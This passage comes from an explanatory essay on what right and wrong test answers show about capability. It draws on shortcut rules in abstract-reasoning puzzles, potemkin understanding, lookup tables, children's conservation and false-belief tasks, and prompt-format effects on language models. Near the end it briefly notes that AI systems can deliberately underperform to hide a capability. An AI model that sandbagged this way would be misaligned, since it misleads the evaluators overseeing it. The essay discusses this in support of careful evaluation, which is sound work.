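Shortcuts are harder to detect because a model can use one on a new item while doing real work on the problem. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) looked for shortcuts by asking models to state the rule behind each answer. They used ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles about simple ideas such as "inside and outside". Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

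In one puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. One person's rule was to output only the middle colour. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 instead found the values that appeared least often and returned the second smallest of them. This rule fitted all the examples and gave the right answer. Claude could use it because the models received the grids as numbers, with a digit for each colour. The human participants saw coloured grids and couldn't have used this rule, because colours have no order.

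OpenAI's o3 got 75.6% of the puzzles right in this format when it could run code, compared with 73% for people. But for about 27% of its right answers, the rule it gave was either one the designers hadn't intended or one that didn't fit the examples. The figure was also about 27% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 19% for Claude and 7% for people. The human figure is uncertain because the researchers couldn't classify the rules for roughly 19% of people's right answers. A model's stated rule may also differ from what it did to get the answer, though the answer matched the rule in over 90% of the cases the researchers checked. All three models date from 2025, and the researchers didn't test newer ones.

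The 27% from Beger and colleagues is the share of right answers that came from an unintended route. Its closest counterpart in the worked example is 0.375, the probability that a pupil who answered correctly lacks the capability. It does not estimate the 0.6, which is how often someone without the capability would have a shortcut. To estimate that, a tester would need to give the puzzles to solvers already known to lack the capability.

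Using a shortcut doesn't prove that the solver lacks the capability. A pupil who can calculate percentages may pick 12 because it is the only small number among the options. When Beger and colleagues gave the models 48 puzzles three times each, the rules a model gave for a puzzle fell into the same category all three times in only about 55% of cases. A model that relies on digit order in one run might therefore use the intended idea in the next.

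### Why a few questions are enough for people

Exams work reasonably well for people, even though teachers can't rule out every shortcut and misunderstanding. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues (2025) formally explain why, and argue that the explanation may not apply to language models.

In their framework, a concept is a set of rules for sorting things, such as the rules that determine which poems are haiku. X is the set of all strings relevant to the concept, including possible definitions and examples. An *interpretation* is a function f that gives each string in X a 1 if it is valid and a 0 if it isn't. One interpretation, f\*, is correct. F_h is the set of interpretations that people can have, so every member of F_h other than f\* is a possible human misunderstanding.

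A *keystone set* S is a minimal set of strings such that if f is in F_h and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*. Anyone who answers every question in S correctly has therefore understood the concept completely. Minimal means that this property would no longer hold if any question were removed.

For example, suppose people interpret "haiku" in only three ways. Some know that it has three lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables, some think the pattern is 5-8-5, and some count any three-line poem as a haiku. The table shows which poems each of them would accept, along with a fourth interpretation that we assume for now nobody holds.

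| Interpretation | 5-7-5 poem | 5-8-5 poem | 4-4-4 poem | 6-5-6 poem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-7-5 (correct) | Yes | No | No | No |
| 5-8-5 | No | Yes | No | No |
| Any three lines | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Any three lines with 17 syllables in total | Yes | No | No | Yes |

The 5-8-5 poem is a keystone on its own, because only people with the correct interpretation reject it. The 5-7-5 and 4-4-4 poems together also form a keystone set, because people who expect 5-8-5 reject the first and people who accept any three lines accept the second.

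Suppose that a language model has the fourth interpretation. It gives the right answer for the first three poems, so it passes both keystone tests, but it wrongly accepts the 6-5-6 poem. Mancoridis and colleagues call this *potemkin understanding*, after the Potemkin villages, façades that gave an impression of substance. A model has it when its interpretation agrees with f\* on every string in a keystone set but differs from f\* on at least one other string. They call each such other string a potemkin.

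A few questions are enough to test whether a person has understood a task, because people misunderstand things in only a few ways. Every wrong interpretation differs from f\* on at least one string, so a correct answer on that string rules it out, and ruling out ten possible misunderstandings takes at most ten questions. If any function could be a person's interpretation, the tester would have to ask about every string in X, because the person could be wrong only about a string the tester left out.

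Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that keystone questions are a valid test for language models if models and people can have the same set of interpretations (F_l = F_h). In fact, it is enough that people can have every interpretation a model can have. A tester who gives a model a medical exam written for doctors relies on something like this assumption, usually without checking it.

A keystone is an extreme case of the second premise, because it makes a fully correct set of answers impossible without the capability, rather than just unlikely. This holds only if each test taker has one fixed interpretation and answers according to it. A pupil who doesn't know what a haiku is has an even chance of rejecting the 5-8-5 poem by guessing.

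### Defining a concept and using it

Mancoridis and colleagues treated a correct definition as a keystone when testing models for potemkin understanding. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. They judged the definitions themselves and found 94.2% of them correct.

Then the models had to use the concepts in three ways. In classification, they judged whether an example was an instance of the concept. In generation, they wrote an instance that met certain constraints. In editing, they changed something so that it became, or stopped being, an instance.

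In one example, OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly explained that an ABAB rhyme scheme alternates rhymes. When asked to complete a poem whose third line had to rhyme with "out", it supplied "soft". It then correctly answered that the two words don't rhyme.

The table below gives what the researchers call the potemkin rate, the proportion of wrong answers on concepts that the model had defined correctly. They doubled the classification rates so that blind guessing between yes and no would score 1.

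| Model | Classification (doubled) | Generation | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| Claude-3.5 | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Gemini-2.0 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Overall | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Because of the doubling, the overall 0.55 means the models misclassified about 27% of the examples, not 55%. The other two columns are ordinary proportions.

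The overall figure for classification also differs between versions of the paper, although the seven rows it averages are the same. In the conference proceedings, Mancoridis and colleagues give it as 0.44, which can't be right because the lowest row is 0.47. The seven rows average 0.55, as the other version gives. The overall figures for generation and editing agree with their rows in both versions.

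Results differed widely between subjects, which the totals don't show. Gemini-2.0 and Qwen2-VL failed every generation task in game theory, while Claude-3.5 failed none on psychological biases. Each model wrote only one response per concept, so these results are based on at most 9 responses per model in game theory and 11 in psychological biases. The standard for a right answer also varied. For classifying biases, the correct answer was the majority view of three psychologists, who read posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting and judged whether the writer showed a given bias. Some of the models' errors there may therefore be reasonable disagreements.

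These results suggest that a correct definition is weak evidence that a model can use a concept, because models define nearly all concepts correctly whether or not they can use them. Suppose, for illustration, that the models could properly use half of the concepts. Even if they defined all of those correctly, they must also have defined at least 88.4% of the rest correctly to reach the overall rate of 94.2%. The likelihood ratio is then at most 1 / 0.884, or 1.13, so a correct definition raises the probability that a model can use the concept from 0.5 to no more than 0.53.

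Mancoridis and colleagues accept that a keystone might need more than a definition. We might not trust a student who can state the quadratic formula until they have applied it a few times. So they also simulated keystones that combined a definition with up to four classification questions, and counted a concept as understood if the model then got ten more questions right. This happened in 19% of cases with the definition alone and 40% with the definition and four questions. The criterion is strict, since someone who gets each question right 85% of the time would get all ten right only about 20% of the time.

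They also tested whether models are consistent. Nine models wrote examples and non-examples of each concept and later judged, in a separate query, whether each was an example. When the reported scores are halved to undo another doubling, the models contradicted themselves about 11% of the time, ranging from under 2% for OpenAI's o3-mini to 32% for GPT-4o. This is a problem for the framework, because an interpretation is a function, which always gives the same answer for the same string. If a model writes a slant rhyme and then judges that it isn't one, it has no single wrong interpretation for a tester to identify.

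A third procedure didn't depend on the 32 concepts. After correctly answering a question from a general-knowledge benchmark, models wrote related questions, answered them, deliberately introduced errors into some of the answers, and then graded the answers. Their grades were wrong about 31% of the time. The researchers double this to 0.62 and call it a lower bound. They reason that a disagreement shows the model made a mistake in either answering or grading, while other mistakes go unnoticed because the model repeats them when grading. This is a fair way to count mistakes, though some may be slips that have little to do with understanding the concept.

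### Do people do this too?

Mancoridis and colleagues describe the rhyming example as a combination of answers that no human would give. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, disputes the assumption behind this, arguing that students often memorise definitions and standard problems to pass exams without understanding them, and that plenty of people can recognise a haiku but not define one. The post also criticises the lack of a human comparison group and says that doubling the rates makes them look worse. The complaint about doubling is right for the classification rates, but the post's corrected table also halves the generation and editing rates, which the researchers had not doubled.

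A real weakness is that the researchers didn't measure how often people who can define "weak dominance" fail to construct a game that has it. They only give examples of mistakes that they think people who understood the concepts wouldn't make. Without that figure, it is unclear whether the gap between defining and using a concept is specific to language models. The writer of the post guesses that people would fail less than 20% to 30% of the time and still considers the results some evidence that models generalise badly.

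However, the objection doesn't justify inferring understanding from a correct definition. If people also recite definitions they can't apply, a correct definition doesn't establish that a person understands the concept either, and teachers should be more careful about relying on definitions.

The seven models are also old, released in 2024 and early 2025, and nobody seems to have published a rerun on later ones. Two later studies looked at related gaps. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) compared how well models recognise what a character in a story knows or believes with how well they use this to predict and judge the character's behaviour. On one benchmark, a Llama model recognised the mental state 99.4% of the time but got only 27.5% of the applied questions right, and the smallest gap for any model was 21 percentage points. But *Can Current Agents Close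 the Discovery-to-Application Gap?* (2026), which studied AI agents in the game Minecraft, found that the most advanced models were rapidly getting better at applying knowledge. So testers shouldn't treat the 2025 failure rates as estimates for current models, but they still can't assume that a model can use a concept just because it can define it.

### Answers from a table

More questions would have exposed many of these failures. Philosophers have asked whether any number of questions could be enough.

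Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) starts with the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Short conversations are easy to fake. Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a program that imitated a psychiatrist by looking for key words. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it might ask what else came to mind about their father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it privately.

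Block therefore considers a much stricter standard that doesn't depend on how gullible the judge is. On this standard, a system has conversational intelligence if it is disposed to reply sensibly to any sequence of messages, including those nobody actually sends. He later replaces the disposition with a capacity, since a paralysed person may be intelligent without being disposed to reply to anything.

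Block's counterexample is a machine that stores every sensible conversation of a fixed length, such as an hour. A person can type only so many characters in an hour, so the list is finite. Whenever the judge types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything said so far and outputs the next line. It would reply sensibly whatever the judge typed, but it would only look up replies. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the internal processing that produces it.

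For any finite set of questions, there is a lookup table that gives the same answers as a perfect calculator. For example, a table of every whole percentage from 1% to 99% of every whole number from 1 to 100 has 9,900 entries. A tester who asks only these questions can't distinguish someone using the table from someone calculating. Asking for 15% of 112 would expose the table, but a larger table would include that too.

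One reply is that the conversation machine is too big to exist. An exchange of only 1,000 characters, using 26 letters and a space, allows 27^1000 possible strings, a number with more than 1,400 digits. Most are gibberish, but the sensible ones would still far outnumber the atoms in the observable universe. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber calls the worry about memorised answers the best argument against behavioural tests, but argues that no memorising machine could pass a Turing test (*In support of behavioral tests of intelligence*, 2015).

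Block's claim is about what intelligence is, so his argument needs only a possible machine. A tester usually wants to know about a machine that exists, and for that purpose the reply is strong. If no table could be big enough, a long and unpredictable conversation is good evidence against memorisation. The reply helps much less with a published benchmark, because a table of answers to 1,000 multiple-choice items needs only 1,000 letters.

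In *Behaviorism and psychologism*, Hanoch Ben-Yami agrees with Block that Block's machine isn't intelligent, but argues that its linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner processes, shows this. If so, a tester could in principle discover this without examining the machine's inner workings.

Block doesn't think a system has to work as people do to be intelligent. He imagines Martians who behave just like us but whose minds use very different mechanisms, and he thinks it would be chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent. Similarly, in the ConceptARC results, a rule that depends on the order of digits is a poor sign of abstract reasoning because it would fail if someone renumbered the colours, not because people wouldn't have thought of it.

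### Which policies the questions can tell apart

No test can exclude every possible table, but a tester can still list the likely ways of producing right answers and choose questions that distinguish between them. *Beyond Local Accuracy* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives a procedure for doing this before running any model.

Each test item is a small logic problem in which the model uses given facts and rules to judge whether a statement is true, false or unknown. Each problem has three versions: the original, one with an edit that changes the correct answer, and one with a "sham" edit that leaves it the same. The model answers with A, B or C, and these letters can be assigned to true, false and unknown in six ways. The tester can either let the model write a letter or compare the probabilities it gives to the three letters. This makes 3 × 6 × 2, or 36, responses per problem.

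The researchers then wrote down seven *policies*, or fixed rules for responding. The ideal policy gets every version right. The second gets the original right but keeps the same answer after any edit, and the third changes its answer after any edit, even a sham one. The fourth always gives the same letter. The fifth works only with some letter assignments, and the last two work only when the tester reads the answer from the probabilities.

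All seven policies give the same correct response when the tester uses only the original question, one letter assignment and one way of reading the answer. The table shows what happens as the tester adds variations. The last column assumes that the tester initially considered all seven policies equally likely and that every response matched the ideal policy's.

| Responses collected | Number of responses | Groups that the tester can distinguish | Other policies that match the ideal one | Probability of the ideal policy |
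|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original question only | 1 | 1 | 6 | 1/7 |
| Plus the edit that changes the answer | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1/4 |
| Plus the sham edit | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1/3 |
| Plus the second way of reading the answer | 6 | 5 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Plus all six letter assignments | 36 | 7 | 0 | 1 |

A correct answer to the original question has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1 here, so the tester learns nothing from it. Luo and colleagues prove that, in general, responses can establish whether a policy has some property only if no policy with the property gives the same responses as one without it. If two such policies do give the same responses, repeating the same questions won't distinguish them, however many times the tester asks.

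A tester who only wants to pick out the ideal policy needs just two of the 36 responses, if they are well chosen. In one, the model answers with a letter to a question whose correct answer has changed, and in the other, the tester reads the probabilities after a sham edit. There are 26 such pairs. Mancoridis and colleagues would call each pair a keystone set for this list of policies.

Luo and colleagues also tried their problems on two small models from 2024, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. In the first experiment, the models answered 232 of 576 original questions correctly, or 40%. They also got the changed version right and kept their answer after the sham edit in only 32 of those cases. They passed the sham check 92% of the time but followed the real change only 17% of the time, so they mostly repeated their original answer. Some of the 232 correct answers were probably lucky guesses, since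 guessing among three options would succeed a third of the time. In a larger experiment with more kinds of change, the models got 62% of the originals right but passed all three checks only 32% of the time.

The real changes replaced a fact that supported the answer, while the sham edits added an unrelated fact, so the models may have reacted partly to the type of edit. The researchers acknowledge this, and also that their seven policies don't cover everything a model might do. For example, a table of the 36 correct replies to a problem would match the ideal policy on all 36. To detect such a table, a tester would have to add it to the list of policies and ask a question it doesn't cover.

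## What a wrong answer supports

Suppose a pupil looks at the bar chart and answers 12.75 instead of 12. The teacher concludes that the pupil can't calculate percentages:

1. The pupil's answer was wrong.
2. A pupil who could calculate percentages would probably have got it right.
3. So this pupil probably can't calculate percentages.

The second premise is doubtful here, because a pupil who misreads the bar as 85 and then calculates correctly gets this answer. The premise is weak whenever someone who has the capability could easily answer wrongly because of the task's form.

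Suppose that pupils who lack the capability always get the item wrong, and that pupils who have the capability misread the chart with probability *d* but get the item right 95% of the time when they read the chart correctly.

P(wrong | capability) = d + (1 − d) × 0.05

The likelihood ratio for a wrong answer is 1 divided by this number. The table starts from a prior probability of 0.5 that the pupil has the capability.

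| Probability that a capable pupil misreads the chart | Likelihood ratio against the capability | Probability of the capability after one wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 0.13 |
| 0.3 | 3.0 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 0.38 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.48 |

A wrong answer is strong evidence that a pupil lacks a capability when the form of the task demands almost nothing else, and very weak evidence when most pupils who have the capability would also get it wrong. Psychologists who study small children have argued for decades about what wrong answers show, because children fail many tasks that seem easy to adults.

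### Rows of tokens

The psychologist Jean Piaget showed children two rows with equal numbers of objects and then spread one row out. Young children tend to think the longer row has more. Piaget concluded that preschool children still judge quantity by appearance, according to *Measuring inhibitory control in children and adults*. At 6 or 7 they understand that moving objects doesn't change how many there are, which psychologists call conservation of number.

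In the 1970s, James McGarrigle and Margaret Donaldson suspected that the experimenter was misleading the children. An adult who asks about the rows, deliberately rearranges one and then asks again seems to hint that the rearrangement matters. So they had a naughty teddy bear disturb the row instead.

JoVE, which publishes filmed demonstrations of experiments, describes a version of this study. In the intentional condition, the experimenter says "Now, watch me" and pushes the tokens in one row together. In the accidental condition, the experimenter acts surprised, warns that the bear is going to spoil the game, and uses the bear's hands to push the tokens together. The child then says whether one row has more or both have the same number. JoVE reports that 12% of answers were correct in the intentional condition and 62% in the accidental one.

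The tokens were rearranged in the same way in both conditions, so not understanding number can't explain the whole difference in results. But the 62% may overstate how well children understood number, because a child who watched the bear and ignored the tokens could have answered correctly by repeating their earlier answer. Experimenters could check this by having the bear steal a token, since a child who is paying attention to the tokens should then say that the rows differ.

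Repeating the question may also be a problem, because adults often ask again when the first answer was wrong. Susan Rose and Marion Blank asked the question only once, after the change, as did Judith Samuel and Peter Bryant in a study of 252 children, and children made fewer mistakes. It is less certain that the repetition caused the mistakes. ShortCutsTV (2017) describes a check in which researchers poured liquid back into the same glass and repeated the question, so that only the repetition could influence the child. They expected each child to respond as on the standard task, but this didn't happen, and they couldn't determine whether the repetition was responsible.

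A question's wording can also affect the answer. In another of Piaget's tasks, a child sees five asters and three tulips and has to say whether there are more asters or more flowers. Children under 8 typically answer "asters", perhaps because they think the adult wants them to compare the two kinds of flower. *Pragmatics in the False-Belief Task* (Baratgin, Dubois-Sage and colleagues, 2020) reports that children succeeded at 5 or 6 when Guy Politzer made the question less ambiguous.

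### Where will Maxi look?

A similar dispute concerns *theory of mind*, the ability to understand that other people have mental states, including mistaken beliefs. In 1983, Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published a test based on a story. Maxi puts his chocolate in the green cupboard and goes out to play. While he is away, his mother moves it to the blue cupboard. The question is where Maxi will look for the chocolate when he comes back.

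Children under 4 usually say the blue cupboard, where the chocolate really is. The experimenter then asks those who get it wrong where Maxi first put the chocolate, to see whether they have just forgotten the story.

This control question doesn't rule out every other explanation. The child also has to hold back what they know about the chocolate and work out what the adult is asking. Baratgin and colleagues point out that a teacher who has just told a story usually asks simple questions to check the pupils followed it. A three-year-old might therefore think the experimenter wants to know where the chocolate is now.

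To test this, the researchers kept the story and the question the same but changed who asked. Some of the 62 three-year-olds answered an adult, and the others answered a humanoid robot introduced as ignorant and slow but keen to learn, with the child as its mentor. The children who answered the robot succeeded significantly more often. This fits the explanation that children misinterpret an adult's question, though a robot may also have held their attention better.

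Other researchers test children without asking them a question. *Interest contagion in violation-of-expectation-based false-belief tasks* describes a well-known experiment in which 15-month-olds watched an actor search for a toy that had moved while she was away. They looked longer when she searched the toy's new location than when she searched where she had left it. The experimenters interpreted the longer looks as surprise, which would mean the infants expected her to act on her mistaken belief. If that interpretation is right, three-year-olds fail the Maxi test because of the way it asks about beliefs, not because they have no idea that people can be wrong.

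But some important non-verbal results have failed to replicate. In 2007, Victoria Southgate, Atsushi Senju and Gergely Csibra reported that 25-month-olds looked ahead to where a person with a false belief would reach. *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity* describes two failed attempts to reproduce this, first with 48 children aged two to three, then with 78 aged 25 months. A similar test did work with 115 adults.

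In *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021), including two of the original researchers, repeated the original procedure as closely as possible with 160 children aged 24 to 26 months. Only about half of the children looked to the right place even when they could predict the person's action without considering a false belief. If children don't predict actions in this easier case, we can't tell from their failure in the harder case whether they understand false beliefs. Kampis and colleagues therefore make no claim about whether two-year-olds have a theory of mind, and conclude only that an important piece of evidence that they do no longer holds.

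The largest recent study, *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues, 2025), tested a simpler distinction, between knowing something and not knowing it. A doctoral thesis by Zimmer, one of the researchers, includes the full manuscript. Forty-seven laboratories showed people a cartoon in which one animal chases another through a forked tunnel with a box at each exit. The animal being chased hides in one box and then moves to the other. The chaser either sees all of this or is away and sees none of it. The chaser then enters the tunnel, and for four seconds an eye-tracker records which exit the viewer watches.

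Viewers who keep track of what the chaser knows should look more at the exit beside the occupied box when the chaser has seen the move. The table shows that exit's share of the time viewers spent looking at the two exits, calculated from the coefficients of the researchers' statistical model.

| Viewers | Chaser knows where the other animal is | Chaser doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| 703 adults | 58% | 38% |
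| 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months | 56% | 66% |

Adults behaved as predicted. Toddlers did the opposite, although they had correctly anticipated the chaser in simpler warm-up films. They may not distinguish knowledge from ignorance, or the films may have been unsuitable for them. Zimmer suggests that the chaser's coming and going made one version harder to follow, and that the still-visible chaser may have distracted toddlers in the other. The adults' results show that the films can reveal the distinction in adults, but not that they can do so in two-year-olds.

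The researchers designed the films to match a later study of false beliefs rather than to be as simple as possible. They therefore said in advance that success would show sensitivity to knowledge, but failure would not show a lack of it.

### Three kinds of obstacle for language models

Millière and Rathkopf think that evaluators often take a language model's failure as proof that it lacks the capability, whereas psychologists consider whether a child who failed might have it anyway. They describe three kinds of obstacle that can make the evaluators' inference wrong.

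One possible reason for a wrong answer is an *auxiliary demand*, something the form of the task requires that isn't part of the capability. For example, a 2024 study by Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank compared two ways of testing whether a model is sensitive to grammar. The first asks the model whether "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied" is better English. The second compares the probabilities the model assigns to the two sentences, without asking it anything. Models often did better on the second test. Answering the question also requires an explicit judgement about grammar, a separate skill that many four-year-olds lack even though they use "has" correctly.

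Auxiliary demands can also make a comparison unfair. Yair Lakretz and colleagues found that people did better than models on sentences with clauses nested inside one another, where the verb has to agree with a distant subject. But the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models got the sentences with no preparation. In 2024, Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the models' prompts to make the preparation more comparable. The models then did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had seen. The models may have learned something from the examples, as the people may have from their training.

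The second kind of obstacle is a limit on computation. Someone who gets a sum wrong in their head may get it right with pen and paper. When a model has to answer immediately, it can do only a limited amount of processing first. Writing out intermediate steps lets it do more.

Millière and Rathkopf also tried a model that can do extra processing without writing anything. They gave it a sentence about someone who puts glow sticks in jars to make lamps but needs larger jars because the ____ were too big. The model favoured "jars" after a few rounds of processing and "glow sticks", the correct answer, after more. Only the amount of processing had changed, so the early mistake didn't show that the model couldn't solve the problem.

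The third kind is interference, in which a model has a working mechanism but another process disrupts it. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small model on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around, so that 9 + 5 = 2 on a 12-hour clock. The model developed a general method for these sums, but answers it had memorised earlier kept spoiling its results on new sums until later in training. Something similar may happen in Piaget's task. *Inhibitory control and visuo-spatial reversibility in Piaget's seminal number conservation task* discusses the rule of thumb that a longer row contains more objects, which can mislead people unless they suppress it.

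One could object that a model with this problem just has a fragile capability. Millière and Rathkopf reply that the general mechanism exists and researchers can isolate it. This is a good reply if the question is what the model has learned, but someone who needs correct sums will care more about whether anything stops the interference. On Harding and Sharadin's definition, the model can do these sums only if it reliably gets them right in some setting.

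### The letter-string dispute

It can be hard to agree on what counts as an auxiliary demand. In 2023, Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that language models matched or beat the average person on several kinds of analogy, including puzzles with strings of letters. A simple puzzle asks what *ijk* becomes if *abc* becomes *abd*. The answer is *ijl*, because the last letter moves on by one.

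Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then tried puzzles with a shuffled alphabet. Suppose the alphabet begins *b, q, m, a, t*. If *bqm* becomes *bqa*, then *qma* should become *qmt*. The models did worse on these puzzles, and Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the new puzzles require counting positions in the list of letters, and that models couldn't do this reliably without a tool for running code. People also have to keep track of positions, but they can do so easily with the list in view.

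Millière and Rathkopf use the dispute to show that a step can be trivial for people but hard for a model. Whether the step is auxiliary depends on what the capability includes. Finding the next letter in a strange alphabet is an extra demand if the capability is seeing that the last letter moves on by one. It is arguably part of the capability if the capability is applying a familiar relation to unfamiliar material.

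Some of the disagreement is easier to test. An evaluator could ask the model only which letter follows *a* in the new alphabet. A model that answers correctly but still fails the analogies has some other problem. The evaluator could also provide a program that looks up the next letter. If the model then succeeds, counting was probably the obstacle. Success is harder to interpret if the model writes the program itself, since that program might solve the whole puzzle.

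These experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, and their failures are now mainly of historical interest. Developers have since trained reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, to work through a problem at length before answering. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2025 that letting a model reason for longer improved its results on difficult mathematics and science questions. Many systems can also run code, which removes much of the difficulty with counting. With code, o3 slightly outscored people on the ConceptARC puzzles, which also test abstract reasoning.

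### When is an excuse legitimate?

A model's defenders can blame its failures on the prompt, the time limit or some interfering process. Von Osten similarly blamed Hans's moods for the horse's wrong answers. If no failure could count against a capability, we can't use the claim that a model has it to predict what the model will do.

Millière and Rathkopf's answer is that researchers should investigate obstacles and not just assume them. They say that a demand is genuine if it makes performance worse, and auxiliary if it is conceptually independent of the capability. In practice, an excuse should meet three conditions:

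- **The demand is separate from the capability.** The tester can say what the capability is without mentioning the demand. Chart reading, for instance, is separate from calculating percentages.
- **Removing it restores success.** The pupil who answered 12.75 should get the item right when the teacher says that the March bar reaches 80. The change mustn't give away the answer or introduce a shortcut, so pupils who can't calculate percentages should still fail.
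- **The tester predicts this in advance.** Before trying the new form, the tester says which change should help and which changes shouldn't.

The third condition matters because a model will eventually pass in some form by luck. Suppose a model guesses on ten questions with two options each, and the pass mark is eight. It has a 5.5% chance of passing in any one form. If its guesses in different forms are independent, it has about a two in three chance of passing in at least one of 20 forms. A tester who reports only the form in which it passed will seem to have found the right prompt. Giving the model new questions in the same form would show whether the success was real.

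If removing a demand doesn't help, another obstacle may remain. But each obstacle the tester removes lowers *d* in the table at the start, so a wrong answer becomes stronger evidence against the capability. A pupil who gets percentage questions wrong with symbols, in a quiet room, with plenty of time and in their first language probably can't calculate percentages.

Researchers can sometimes examine a language model's internal mechanisms, which Millière and Rathkopf recommend when behaviour leaves the cause of a failure unclear. In principle, this could distinguish a model that has no suitable mechanism from one in which something suppresses that mechanism.

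### Testing a model in its best form

If an unsuitable form can hide a capability, testers might use whichever form suits the model best. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026) show how much this can matter in *Models Know Models Best*. They gave 22 models the same multiple-choice questions in two formats. In the lettered format, the prompt lists all the options and the model picks a letter. In the likelihood format, the prompt contains only the question, and the researchers calculate the probability the model assigns to each option as a continuation, adjusting for length.

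| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Lettered format | Likelihood format |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Answer science questions | 77.8% | 41.5% |
| MMLU | Answer questions on 57 academic and professional subjects | 63.6% | 40.1% |
| HellaSwag | Choose the most plausible continuation of a passage | 34.4% | 70.8% |
| PIQA | Choose a sensible way to complete a physical task | 60.3% | 78.0% |

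Someone who used only the lettered format on HellaSwag would conclude that these models do little better than the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Someone who used only the likelihood format would badly underestimate the models' knowledge of science. Putting up to ten worked examples in the prompt reduced the gaps between formats but often didn't close them.

It is also hard to tell which format will suit a question. When Lee and colleagues trained a program to choose a format for each question using grammatical rules written by people, accuracy usually fell. On OpenBookQA, another science benchmark, accuracy averaged 17 percentage points lower than when the models used the better format for every question.

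Training the program on the models' own successes and failures gave much better results, but these gains are hard to interpret because the program also received the position of the correct answer. Suppose a model always picks the first of two options in one format and the second in the other. A program given the correct position can choose the right format every time, and the model will score 100% without understanding anything.

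Something like this seems to have happened on WinoGrande, which has two options per question. Choosing the format raised the score of a very small model, Qwen3 0.6B, from 53% to 81%. Qwen3 8B, which is more than ten times larger, scored only 71% with the same method. Choosing one format for a whole benchmark is much safer, because a single choice can't be tailored to thousands of separate answers.

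According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, some researchers want to compare models and people using identical tests, while others want tests adapted to how each works. Identical tests may not be fairer, because Lampinen's results show that the same sentence can be a different challenge for a person who has practised and a model that has had no examples.

A best-form score also leaves out how the model performs on the other forms of the task. Suppose one model scores 95% with one prompt and 40% with each of four others, while a second scores 90% with all five. The first has the higher best score but averages only 51%, so it would be a poor choice for customers who write their own prompts. The best score is more relevant when a developer controls the prompt, or when someone wants to know what a determined user could get the model to do. Reporting the range along with the best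 score would serve all of these readers.

### Scores below chance

A wrong answer can be evidence that the person has the capability. In the earlier multiple-choice item, a pupil who chooses 68 has probably worked out that 15% of 80 is 12 and then subtracted it from 80, as if the question had asked for a sale price. A pupil who chooses 65 has probably just subtracted 15. Both score 0, but only the first has shown any skill with percentages.

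A series of wrong answers can be informative even when no single one is. In the conservation task, a child chooses among three answers, so a child who guessed would be right about a third of the time. The 12% success rate in the intentional condition is well below this, which suggests that many of the children were following a rule, such as judging by length. Children who judged by length had noticed that it changed and compared the rows, so they understood part of the task.

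Clinicians use the same reasoning when they suspect that a patient is exaggerating a memory problem. In one kind of test, the patient looks at 50 pictures and then sees 50 pairs, each containing one of those pictures and a new one. The patient has to choose the familiar picture. Someone with no memory of the pictures would guess and get about 25 right. The probability of getting 15 or fewer right by guessing is:

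P(X ≤ 15) = [C(50, 0) + C(50, 1) + … + C(50, 15)] / 2^50 ≈ 0.003

Here C(50, k) is the number of ways to get exactly k of the 50 right. Such a low score is so unlikely by chance that the patient probably recognised many of the pictures and chose the others. For example, a patient who recognised 20, deliberately got them all wrong and guessed the remaining 30 would score 15 on average.

The clinician can't tell the patient's motive from the score. Someone who thought the instruction was to choose the *new* picture would also score far below 25, so the clinician should check that the patient understood. If 1,000 people with no memory of the pictures took the test, about three would score this low by luck.

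A score near 25 doesn't prove that the memory loss is real either, since a patient who knows how the test works can get half the answers wrong on purpose. AI systems can also underperform deliberately, so a low score is weaker evidence that a system lacks a capability when the system may have a reason to hide it.

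## When two forms pose the same task

Treating the coat problem and the bar chart as forms of one task is an assumption, and anyone who calls a change of wording "superficial" makes the same kind of assumption. The amount of visible change is a poor guide to whether two forms pose the same task. Changing one word in the coat problem's last question, so that it reads "How many dollars does the buyer pay?", changes the right answer from 12 to 68. Redrawing the problem as a bar chart changes nearly everything on the page, but the answer is still 12.

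### Three kinds of equivalence

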